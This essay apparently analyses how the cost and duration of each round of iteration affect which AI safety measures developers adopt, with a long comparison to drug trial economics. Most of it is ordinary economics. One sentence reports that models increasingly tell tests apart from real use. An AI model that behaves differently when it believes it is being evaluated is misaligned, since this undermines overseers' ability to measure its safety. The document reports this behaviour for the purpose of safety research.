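# How iteration cost shapes which safety measures AI developers adopt

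## What does it mean to iterate on a safety measure?

Companies that build AI models make them safer largely by trial and error. A team makes a change, applies it to a model, measures the result and usually repeats the process. The change may be to the data a model learns from, the training itself, the tests before release, or the software that surrounds the model once people are using it. Any such change meant to reduce harm is a safety measure. Trying one out can take anywhere from an afternoon to months, which may affect which measures developers adopt.

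If a chatbot gives useful advice to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, its developer can try to stop this in at least three ways. It can add a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. It can redo the last stages of training so that the model refuses such requests. Or it can remove the dangerous biology from the huge body of text the model first learned from and train a new model from the beginning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) divides safeguards for downloadable models in a similar way: restricting access to an ability, removing it after the main training, or preventing it from developing.

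A change to a filter is the quickest to test. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filter that judges text against a written policy, which the developer supplies with the text. To change this filter, the developer edits the policy and reruns the test cases. No retraining is needed, so the wait is about as long as the test cases take. Redoing the last stages of training takes hours or days. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), single runs of safety training on three existing models took about 6, 12 and 30 hours, and each cost less than $20.

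Removing the material from the original training data is slower still. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and training a model on the filtered text then took about five days on 128 of them. The model was small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). For leading models, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts this training stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

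### The stages at which a measure can act

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model acquires most of its general knowledge at this stage by learning to predict large amounts of text or other data. Safety measures during pretraining usually change the data, either by removing harmful material or by adding material that teaches safer behaviour.

Few developers publish a timeline of their training, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an open model with 32 billion parameters. On a cluster of 1,024 H100s, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, including about 45 days of pretraining.

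Mid-training comes next, a shorter stage in which the model continues training on a selected set of data. For Olmo 3 it took about a day and a half. Developers mostly use it to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, but they can also include safety data. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tried this and found that models kept most of the added safety after later training on general data with no safety examples. If that holds for larger models, mid-training offers some of the durability of a pretraining measure in a small fraction of the time.

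Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves with users. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. In preference training, the developer gives the model pairs of answers and adjusts it towards the better of each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. These stages took about nine days for Olmo 3, and the team ran each one several times to find the best settings. Bengio and colleagues write that developers across the industry also alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

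Deployment measures act on the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. A filter blocks a harmful request or answer before it gets through. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters of this kind at Anthropic. They wrote rules defining categories of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate thousands of examples from those rules, and trained the filters on the examples. To meet a new threat, they rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter, which is more work than editing a policy but far less than retraining the main model. A monitor checks content without delaying the answer. OpenAI uses its own safety model this way in some cases, which still lets the company step in.

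Testing before release also counts as a safety measure, although a test by itself doesn't change the model. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and which other measures it needs. Some tests are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark in minutes. Others need people, either for red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, or for controlled studies that compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

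### What one round costs

An iteration, or round, is one cycle of changing a safety measure, applying it to a model and measuring the result. The iteration cost is the computing power, staff time and money a round uses. The cycle time is the calendar time from the start of a round to a usable result.

Cost and time often rise together, but a developer can trade one for the other. When Ettinger and colleagues were choosing a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning (a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model), they tried four candidates at once, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. Trying them one after another on 256 chips would have used the same computing power and taken six days. A company with plenty of chips can therefore run more attempts per week, though extra chips don't as easily let it learn from one attempt before starting the next.

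The word "usable" matters in the definition of cycle time because a pretraining measure can look effective when pretraining ends and then weaken as later training changes the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) checks for this by testing each model straight after pretraining, after a standard round of post-training, and again after further training on harmless mathematics problems. A developer that wants this much assurance has to take every candidate through the later stages before it knows whether the change to pretraining worked.

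Thorough testing can also slow iteration on a measure that is quick to change. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their filter, offered up to $15,000 for a successful method, and logged an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts. Retraining a filter may be quick, but a developer that repeated this exercise after every change would wait a long time for each result. A measure's cycle time therefore depends heavily on the standard of evidence, as well as on the stage at which the measure acts.

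For this reason, developers rarely run a full round each time. They use a proxy, a quick or cheap measurement in place of the outcome that matters. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't reasonably test whether their model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they gave it questions about related but harmless laboratory knowledge. A small model can also serve as a proxy for a large one. The Olmo 3 team worked out its training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint; for example, they may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient survives. Proxies make a round cheaper and shorter, but there is a risk that the proxy will improve without any improvement in the real outcome.

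All of these are development costs. A measure can also have a running cost, which is what it costs each time someone uses the finished model. OpenAI's policy-reading filter is cheap to revise but expensive to run, because it reasons through the policy for the content it checks. In some of the company's launches, this kind of safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing power. Data filtering is expensive to revise, because each full round requires a new model, but a model trained on filtered data costs no more to run than any other model of its size. The filtering by O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1 percent to the computing power for training.

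Running costs can also fall quickly once engineers work on them. The first filters from Sharma and colleagues added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a version that adds far less. Running cost and iteration cost are easy to confuse when interpreting developers' choices. If a company rejects a filter because it would slow every answer, it is reacting to running cost, and its decision is not evidence either way about iteration cost.

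### Drug trials and the hypothesis

Drug companies work with much longer rounds. *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the usual sequence of trials. Phase 1 gives a new drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, to find out how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 gives it to as many as several hundred patients, for up to two years, to learn more about side effects and get early evidence that it works. Phase 3 has to show a real benefit, and takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years, because small or short trials can miss rare and slow effects. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the average cost per drug at $7.1 million for phase 1, $21.0 million for phase 2 and $89.3 million for phase 3. Phase 3 costs the most, despite costing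 less per patient than phase 1, because each trial enrols about 630 people and companies run about three such trials per drug. Phase 3 is also usually the longest. Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, found that it ran longer than phase 2 in eight of the nine disease areas they list (vaccines were the exception). The overall mean was 30.2 months for both phases because long cancer trials are concentrated in phase 2. These costs mean a company has to choose which drugs to take forward, and the set of projects it funds at one time is its portfolio.

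Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked whether the length of trials biases that choice. They call the time between inventing a product and being able to sell it the commercialization lag. It can vary widely even within one disease, as in their comparison of a 3-year trial in advanced prostate cancer with an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer. They suspected that companies underinvest in drugs with long lags, even when those drugs would do a great deal of good.

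The corresponding hypothesis about AI is that, among measures of equal safety value, developers favour those with cheap, short rounds of iteration. Measures have equal safety value if they would reduce harm by the same amount once they worked. This condition excludes cases where developers choose filters over changes to pretraining data, for example, simply because filters protect people better.

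Some arithmetic shows why the hypothesis is plausible. Suppose a team has 90 days before a release. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 took about two days per round, including evaluation, so the team could fit in 45 such rounds. It could fit in only one round that began with pretraining. Suppose also that each round of either kind has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a fix good enough to release. The chance of at least one success in *n* rounds is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or 5 percent for one round and about 90 percent for 45. Real rounds aren't independent, since a team learns from its failures and may also repeat its mistakes. The team could also use small models to test the pretraining change beforehand. Still, a manager would need a lot of confidence in the pretraining plan to choose it.

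A manager who cares about safety could still make this calculation. Budish and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a planner who cared only about the public good would also prefer projects that finish sooner, other things being equal. A preference for short rounds can therefore be reasonable, but it becomes a problem if developers give speed more weight than the public would want and pass over slow measures that would have prevented more harm.

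The hypothesis that iteration cost shapes adoption is hard to test because there is no common scale for comparing the safety value of, say, a filter and a cleaned dataset. The most useful cases are those in which a round of iteration becomes cheaper or shorter while the measure stays as good as it was. If developers then adopt the measure, iteration cost was probably part of the reason they hadn't adopted it earlier.

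## How do trial length and cost change which drugs companies develop?

If drug companies avoid slow projects, much of the evidence is missing because it consists of drugs that nobody developed. No registry lists those drugs or how long their trials would have taken. Budish and colleagues got around this by studying cancer. Doctors classify cancers by the organ where they start and how far they have spread at diagnosis. Researchers can therefore list the groups of patients that companies could have tried to help and count the trials for each group, including those that companies mostly ignored.

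Cancer patients' survival time can also be used to estimate how long a trial would take, even if the trial never took place. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when most patients live for a decade than when most die within a year or two. The 3-year and 18-year prostate cancer trials fit this pattern. In the 3-year trial, on advanced cancer, researchers followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and found that the drug added 3.9 months of life. In the 18-year trial, on early cancer, they followed patients for a median of 9.1 years. A private company paid for the 3-year trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

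### Fewer trials where patients live longer

Budish and colleagues combined the National Cancer Institute's registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long American cancer patients survived. This gave them 201 groups of patients, such as people whose breast cancer hadn't spread beyond the breast. Each group had between 221 and 7,385 trials, with an average of 945.

The sickest patients had the most trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body and had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent. Just over 6,000 were for localized cancer, which had a survival rate of about 70 percent. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had come back after treatment, while only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Patients with late-stage cancer also lose more years of life, but adjusting for this did little to change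 the pattern.

Across the 201 groups, those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 8.7 percent fewer trials. The difference rose to about 11 percent when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients in each group, a rough measure of market size. The pattern held when they compared different stages of the same cancer. It also held when they left out metastatic cancer, so it doesn't just reflect a large amount of research on dying patients.

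Trial length may not have caused this pattern. Early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, or patients close to death may be willing to pay more for treatment. Even if trial length was the cause, the public also prefers quicker projects, so we can't call the pattern a distortion without some idea of how much delay should matter.

### Why delay costs a company more than the public

The paper's model compares what a drug is worth to its maker with what it is worth to everyone. The public benefits from the day the drug goes on sale until something better replaces it. The company earns high profits only while it holds a patent, and it usually has to file for the patent before trials begin. Each year of trials therefore uses up a year of the patent. The company may also be more impatient than the public, for example if its managers care too much about results in the next few years.

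In the model, the commercialization lag is *t* years, and the patent lasts *T* years from the date of invention. The public's discount factor, *d*, is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit this year, after allowing for the chance that a better drug comes along. The company's discount factor is *h* × *d*, where *h* is at most 1 and represents the company's extra impatience. If *h* is 1, the company is as patient as the public.

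Let *p* be the chance that the drug succeeds. The company can then expect the following number of years of patent-protected sales, after discounting:

EML = *p* × [(*hd*)^*t* + (*hd*)^(*t*+1) + … + (*hd*)^(*T*−1)] = *p* × [(*hd*)^*t* − (*hd*)^*T*] / (1 − *hd*)

EML stands for effective monopoly life. The corresponding figure for the public is the effective total life, or ETL. It uses the public's discount factor, and it doesn't stop when the patent expires:

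ETL = *p* × [*d*^*t* + *d*^(*t*+1) + …] = *p* × *d*^*t* / (1 − *d*)

Dividing EML by ETL cancels *p* and gives, loosely speaking, the share of the drug's useful life from which the company profits:

EML / ETL = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*) × [*h*^*t* − *h*^*T* × *d*^(*T*−*t*)]

This holds as long as the lag is shorter than the patent term. If the lag is longer, the patent expires before the drug goes on sale, and the company's share is zero.

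The choice between projects depends on whether the share changes with the lag. If the patent never expired and the company had no extra impatience, the share would be 1 at every lag. Delay would still make a project less attractive, but by the same proportion for the company as for the public. With a fixed patent term or some extra impatience, the share falls as the lag grows. The table shows this for the lags in the two prostate cancer trials, with a discount factor of 0.95. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured *h* for a real drug company in this work.

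| Assumptions | Company's share at a 3-year lag | Company's share at an 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year patent, no extra impatience (*h* = 1) | 58% | 10% |
| Patent never expires, extra impatience (*h* = 0.95) | 44% | 20% |
| 20-year patent and extra impatience (*h* = 0.95) | 36% | 4% |

Suppose a drug with a 3-year lag is only just worth developing, both for the public and for a company that has a 20-year patent and is no more impatient than the public. A second drug has the same cost and chance of success but an 18-year lag. It would need about 2.2 times the yearly benefit to be worth developing for the public, and about 13 times the yearly profit to be worth developing for the company. Many drugs that are worth the wait for the public will fall between those two thresholds.

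The model leaves out some things that soften the effect. US law extends some patents by up to five years to make up for time spent in trials. In the example without extra impatience, five more years of patent would raise the company's share at the 18-year lag from 10 to 30 percent, which is still about half its share at 3 years. The model also assumes that cheap copies end the company's profits as soon as the patent expires, although some brands keep making money.

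### Testing whether delay is the cause

To find out whether delay itself reduces research, Budish and colleagues studied leukemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and lymph system. For these cancers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts surrogate endpoints based on blood cell counts and similar measures, which doctors widely regard as good signs of longer survival. In the study's sample of approved drugs, 92 percent of those for blood cancers were approved on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 percent of those for other cancers. The length of a blood cancer trial therefore depends much less on how long patients live.

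Among blood cancers, the groups with higher survival had more trials, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that early cancers get little research because the science is hard or demand is low, since the same should be true of blood cancers. Blood cancers also had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, although the difference falls to between 59 and 78 percent after allowing for market size. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, describes the 112 percent as extra private investment, but the figure covers all trials, including publicly funded ones.

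Blood cancers had more trials than other cancers where survival was long, but about the same number where it was short. Surrogate endpoints could explain this pattern, because they save little time when patients die quickly. The pattern is fairly good evidence against the explanation that blood cancers are simply easier to study, which would have produced extra trials even where survival was short. Slow blood cancers in particular might still be easy to treat or especially profitable, so a study that followed one cancer before and after regulators accepted a surrogate endpoint would be more convincing. From their comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the lag by a year raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

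This test can't show that companies respond to delay more than they should. The paper therefore also compares publicly and privately funded trials, on the assumption that public funders come closer to the public's preferences. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Both kinds of funder preferred short trials, as the model predicts, but the preference was stronger among private funders. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials in the registry that had a known funder and ran for more than 20 years, the length of a US patent.

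The comparison has some weak points. The registry doesn't record the funder for about half of the trials. Public funders may also choose long trials because companies neglect them. The gap would then still be a sign of neglect, but we could learn less from its size. On the other hand, many publicly funded trials test new uses of drugs that companies have already developed, which could make public research look more like private research.

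The history of cancer prevention fits the same account. A prevention trial has to wait for cancer to develop in healthy people, so it should be especially unattractive to companies. When Budish and colleagues wrote, the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Four relied on surrogate endpoints. For the cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, researchers measured infection with the virus that causes the disease rather than waiting for the cancer itself. The other two relied mainly on publicly funded trials. One of these, tamoxifen, was already on sale as a breast cancer treatment when a public trial showed that it could also prevent the disease in women at high risk.

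### What the missing research may have cost

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of long lags. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both more and less deadly blood cancers. Among other cancers, the improvement was smaller for those with higher starting survival rates, which are the cancers for which the model predicts the most missing research. If other cancers had followed the same trend as blood cancers, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. Budish and colleagues convert this into 1.07 extra years of life per patient, or about 890,000 life-years for all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. At $100,000 per life-year, that is worth $89 billion.

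The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years at the same dollar value per life-year. It also depends on the assumption that blood cancers show what would have happened with other cancers if their trials had been shorter.

The 890,000 life-years are the total lost because trials are long rather than short. Some of that loss would remain even if companies weighed delay exactly as the public does, so the figure doesn't measure the distortion alone, or how many life-years better incentives could save if trials stayed as long as they are.

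### Patents, impatience and the need to raise money

The cancer data can't show whether the patent system or impatience has the larger effect. As the table shows, either one is enough to make the company's share fall as the lag grows, and Budish and colleagues say they can't rank them. This limits how well the result applies to other industries, because where patents matter little, only the part of the effect that comes from impatience would carry over.

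Budish and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can check the calculations. The later work considered here supports the broader idea with different data. In *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2020) looked at how long the FDA took to review drugs it approved between 1999 and 2005, and found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where they could expect a longer review. Waiting for a regulator adds time without adding patients to a trial, so this finding comes closer to separating the effect of delay from the effect of cost. It doesn't separate the effect of companies' impatience from that of lost patent time, though, because patents keep running during the review.

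A recent change in US law is better evidence of how companies respond when they have less time to earn high profits. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate the prices of some drugs that have been on the market for several years. NPC (2026), from a research group funded by the drug industry, revisits its earlier finding that companies started fewer trials of already approved drugs after the law passed, while government-funded trials showed no such fall. The decline was larger for small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, than for biologics, which come from living cells. Small-molecule drugs become eligible for negotiation sooner after approval, so we would expect this difference if companies care about how many profitable years they have left. However, the industry has an obvious interest in this finding. The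 law also lowers the prices companies can expect, so it is hard to attribute the decline to the shorter period alone.

A third explanation is difficulty raising money, which would look the same as impatience in the data. Conter and Ion (2025) put the average time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 6.05 years, and at 10.12 years for cancer drugs. The longer a company waits for revenue, the more likely it is to need new investors along the way. Large companies can cover the gap with sales of existing drugs, but the 20 largest sponsored only about a fifth of the trials in this sample. A small company might turn down a long project because it isn't sure it can pay for the last few years, even if its managers are patient.

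The lag is also partly a company's own choice. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) study a rule that requires companies to publish their trial results, and argue that a company may slow its own work to learn from its rivals first. This is a problem for any study that compares investment with the actual length of trials. Budish and colleagues largely avoid it, because companies don't choose how long patients with a given cancer normally live.

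### The price of a trial, including the failures

The cost of a trial is hard to separate from its length. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) measured trials in patient-months, where one patient-month is one patient in a trial for one month. Among 268 drug companies, 1 percent more patient-months was associated with about 0.92 percent more research spending, and an additional patient-month cost $6,475 on average. Enrolling twice as many patients can therefore cost a company the same as following them for twice as long, but only the longer trial delays the drug.

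Failures add a great deal to the cost of each approved drug. Sertkaya and colleagues give the average length of each phase, its cost per drug, and the chance that a drug gets through it. Dividing a phase's cost by the chance that a drug entering it eventually reaches the market gives that phase's cost per approved drug.

| Phase | Average length | Cost per drug | Chance of moving on | Cost per approved drug, counting failures |
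|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8 months | $7.1 million | 60.2% | $57 million |
| 2 | 34.0 months | $21.0 million | 35.9% | $101 million |
| 3 | 38.0 months | $89.3 million | 65.5% | $154 million |

Phase 3 costs more than 12 times as much as phase 1 per drug tested, but less than three times as much per drug that reaches the market, because companies have to put eight drugs through phase 1 for each one that gets there. Companies also have reason to find failures early, since about a third of the drugs that enter phase 3 fail it, and each of those costs $89.3 million in that phase alone. A better phase 2 test that caught some of these drugs would save money even for a company that didn't mind how long trials took.

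Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that companies spend an average of $172.7 million to develop a drug, including laboratory work and studies after approval. Including spending on drugs that fail raises this to $515.8 million. Adding the return the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million. This last increase, about $364 million, is in effect the cost of having money tied up during development. It depends heavily on the assumed return, here 11 percent a year after inflation.

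Other estimates differ widely, so an average is a poor guide to the decision that any one company faces. For 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019, Mulcahy and colleagues found a mean cost of $1.31 billion but a median of $708 million, including failures and the cost of capital. Excluding two of the drugs lowered the mean by about a quarter. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites a 2010 estimate by Paul and colleagues of $1.778 billion. For a single phase 2 or phase 3 trial, *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* found published estimates of $7 million to $221 million, and none of the 22 publications it reviewed gave a full breakdown of one trial's costs. The tuberculosis trial itself cost €34 million.

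Trial length seems to explain companies' choices among cancers better than their choice between cancer and other diseases, which may depend more on prices and scientific opportunities. Teslo expects money to flow towards cancer research because its trials can finish fairly quickly. But Sertkaya and colleagues put the average phase 3 for a cancer drug at 57.7 months, well above the average for all drugs, and the full cost of developing one at $1.2 billion.

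### How risk and cost change the mix of drugs

A company can also avoid a project because it is likely to fail, however long it takes. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) studied this by measuring how closely each new drug candidate resembled earlier ones in chemical structure. A score of 0 means two drugs share no fragments, and a score of 1 means they have the same set of atoms and bonds. The cholesterol drug Zocor, for example, scores 0.82 against the earlier drug Mevacor. More than 15 percent of new candidates scored above 0.8, making them close copies, or "me-too" drugs.

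Novel drugs were riskier but more valuable. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty was associated with a 24 percent lower chance of FDA approval and with patents worth about 10 percent more. Novel drugs made up 56 percent of the drugs developed by large companies, which can absorb a failure more easily, and 47 percent of those developed by small ones.

Krieger and colleagues tested whether the fear of running short of money was holding companies back by studying the 2003 expansion of Medicare to cover prescription drugs. The change promised more revenue to companies that sold drugs to older people, especially if those drugs had many years of protection from competition left. The companies that gained most developed more novel drugs, with little or no increase in me-too drugs. The novel drugs were for patients of all ages, including children, so the companies weren't just responding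 to new demand from older patients. The response was strong among listed companies with little cash in reserve and absent among those that had plenty.

*Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, by Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, is less encouraging about the same expansion. It found more biotechnology products for diseases of old age, but mostly for diseases that already had several treatments. There was no increase in products for rare diseases or in those the FDA singled out for faster handling. Both results can be right, because Dranove and colleagues asked where demand had grown, whereas Krieger and colleagues asked which companies had become richer. A new chemical structure is also not always a medical advance. Crestor and Lipitor have quite different structures, yet doctors often prescribe one in place of the other.

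Risk of failure seems to push companies towards copies of existing drugs, but more expensive trials may push them towards new ones. In 2008 the FDA issued guidance asking for evidence that new drugs for type 2 diabetes were safe for the heart, which could mean large additional trials. McCaughan reported in the trade publication Pink Sheet that development costs had risen sharply and that big companies had become less interested in buying diabetes drugs similar to existing ones. The rate at which diabetes drugs entered phase 2 fell by 31 percent relative to drugs for other digestive and metabolic conditions. Among the diabetes drugs that did enter phase 2, the share that worked in a new way rose from 49 to 72 percent. There was no comparable change in phase 1 or phase 3, so the evidence is not fully consistent.

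The shift probably happened partly because a me-too drug shares its market with similar products, so a large extra cost can wipe out its profit, while a novel drug has more profit to spare. Many people in the field had warned that the guidance would end diabetes research. According to Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018), almost all the experts who reviewed the guidance ten years later agreed that it had done good.

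But proving that a drug works sometimes costs so much that companies avoid even promising ones. Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Tests in rats predict the effect of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for drugs in general. But fractures are rare, so to show that its drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. A high risk of failure can't explain this, but low demand might, if patients and insurers are content with existing drugs. The example also can't show whether companies are avoiding the cost or the wait, since osteoporosis trials are both expensive and long.

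## How does the cost of one round affect a developer's choice of safety measure?

AI developers' most expensive rounds also tend to be their longest, as they are for companies that test osteoporosis drugs. But a few research teams have published enough detail about their training runs for us to look at cost and time separately. With these figures and some simple models, we can work out how each would affect a developer's choice between safety measures.

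### The cost of one training run

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each H100 chip. Pretraining took about 977,000 chip-hours, or $1.95 million. A single run of supervised fine-tuning took about 9,200 chip-hours, or $18,000, so one pretraining run cost as much as about 100 fine-tuning runs. The team repeated the post-training stages because there is less theory to predict which settings will work than for pretraining.

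Two safety projects give figures for smaller models. The experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* used Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one workstation with four graphics chips. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model good values from the start of pretraining. They added short comments to about 10 percent of the training documents. In these comments, an imagined assistant reacts to the text according to a written list of principles. They also tested a cheaper version that added the comments only in a mid-training stage.

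| Stage | Model and parameters | Hardware | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 512 H100s, then 1,024 | 44.5 days | 977,000 |
| Pretraining | Persona model, 3 billion | 160 GH200s | 40 hours | 6,300 |
| Pretraining | Persona model, 1.7 billion | 80 GH200s | 9.9 hours | 790 |
| Mid-training | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 1,024 H100s | 1.5 days | 37,000 |
| Mid-training | Persona model, 3 billion | 160 GH200s | 12 hours | 1,900 |
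| Mid-training | Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 RTX Pro 6000s | 9 hours | 36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 256 H100s | 36 hours | 9,200 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 RTX Pro 6000s | 1.6 hours | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 RTX Pro 6000s | 17–19 hours | 68–76 |
| Automated tests | Qwen3, 4 billion | 4 RTX Pro 6000s | 1–2 hours | 4–8 |

The chips differ in speed and the models were trained on very different amounts of text, so comparing stages of the same model is more reliable than comparing models. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, mid-training took nearly six times as long as fine-tuning. For the larger persona model, pretraining took more than three times as many chip-hours as mid-training, even though mid-training wasted much of its computing power on padding. The mid-training figure for Olmo 3 covers two parallel runs and their evaluation.

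Later stages don't always take less time or compute, though. Reinforcement learning took about twice as long as mid-training for Qwen3, because the model has to write several answers to every prompt. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which took about 113,000 chip-hours, three times as many as mid-training. A developer may therefore need more time to test a new reward than to test new mid-training data.

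Preparing the data can take longer than training on it. Each size of Qwen3 took 3 to 5 days to write and filter its own mid-training data, while training the 4-billion-parameter version took 9 hours. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 chip-hours to generate comments for their larger model, more than twice as many as they used to pretrain it. Before that, they made about 50 revisions to the instructions for the AI model that graded sample comments. A team can reuse a dataset in later runs, so the first round of a data-based measure usually takes much more time and computing than a round that changes only the training settings.

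Breakdowns also lengthen the cycle. A full set of preference-training runs for Olmo 3 needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

### The cost of testing the result

Testing adds to the cost of every round, especially for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the cost of running three leading models through five sets of agent tasks. One pass through one set cost between $64 and $2,270. Those tasks measure ability, but safety tests for agents work similarly. *Risky-Bench* (2026) looked for unsafe behaviour in about 1,000 task runs per model, at an estimated cost of $50 to $500. The upper figure may be too low, since the text volumes and prices in the paper imply about $1,050 for the most expensive model.

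One pass costs far less than an $18,000 fine-tuning run, but Shi and colleagues note that a team may test an agent dozens of times in one development cycle. Thirty passes at the highest price would cost $68,000. For small changes to small models, where a training run can cost less than $20, testing may well cost more than training.

High prices can also lead to weaker evidence. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, ran each model only once, as the earlier OSWorld test had. The paper suggests that OSWorld used single runs partly because each could cost thousands of dollars, and partly because results should vary little across more than 300 tasks. Shi and colleagues propose saving money by stopping a task once the agent's behaviour makes its success or failure predictable. This cut steps by 13 to 26 percent, and 89 to 97 percent of the predictions were correct. The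 saving is useful but tiny compared with the difference in cost between fine-tuning and pretraining.

Tests that need people cost far more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that the expert time that went into GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, cost $566,296, assuming five reviews per task at 109 minutes each. The paper describes this figure as rough and probably too low. It implies a wage of about $47 an hour. At that wage, the 3,000 hours people spent attacking Anthropic's early filter would be worth about $140,000, nearly the cost of eight fine-tuning runs of Olmo 3. Anthropic didn't pay that amount, but the comparison suggests that a large study with people can cost more than the training it tests.

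### How many attempts fit before a release

The earlier example of a team with 90 days before a release considered only time, but money can limit the number of attempts too. Let *W* be the time before release, *t* the cycle time, *B* the budget and *c* the cost of a round. If the developer makes one attempt after another, the number of rounds is

*n* = min(*W* / *t*, *B* / *c*), rounded down.

As before, if each round has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of having a working measure by the release date is

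1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* for real safety measures. A developer has 12 weeks and $3 million. A round of post-training takes a week and costs $100,000, so the developer can afford 30 rounds but has time for only 12. A round that begins with pretraining takes ten weeks and costs $2.5 million, so the developer has time and money for only one.

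Suppose each post-training attempt has a 15 percent chance of working and each pretraining attempt a 40 percent chance. The chance that at least one of twelve post-training rounds works is 1 − 0.85^12, or about 86 percent, compared with 40 percent for the single pretraining round. The pretraining change is therefore less than half as likely to be ready in time, even though it is more than twice as likely to work on any one attempt. Post-training has the higher chance of success from its fourth round onward.

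Four simultaneous pretraining runs would have about an 87 percent chance of success but cost $10 million, compared with at most $1.2 million for the post-training work. With $3.7 million, the developer could make one pretraining attempt alongside 12 post-training attempts on an existing model. If either measure would be good enough, the developer would have about a 91 percent chance of getting at least one.

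Independence is again the weakest assumption, since twelve attempts to train out a dangerous skill might all fail for the same reason, for example because fine-tuning only hides a skill the model learned in pretraining. If there is a 50 percent chance that no post-training change can work, and each attempt otherwise has a 30 percent chance of success, the first attempt still has a 15 percent chance, but the chance of success within 12 attempts falls from 86 to 49 percent. If there is a 70 percent chance that no post-training change can work, and each attempt otherwise has a 50 percent chance, the chance of success within 12 attempts is 30 percent, which is worse than the single pretraining attempt.

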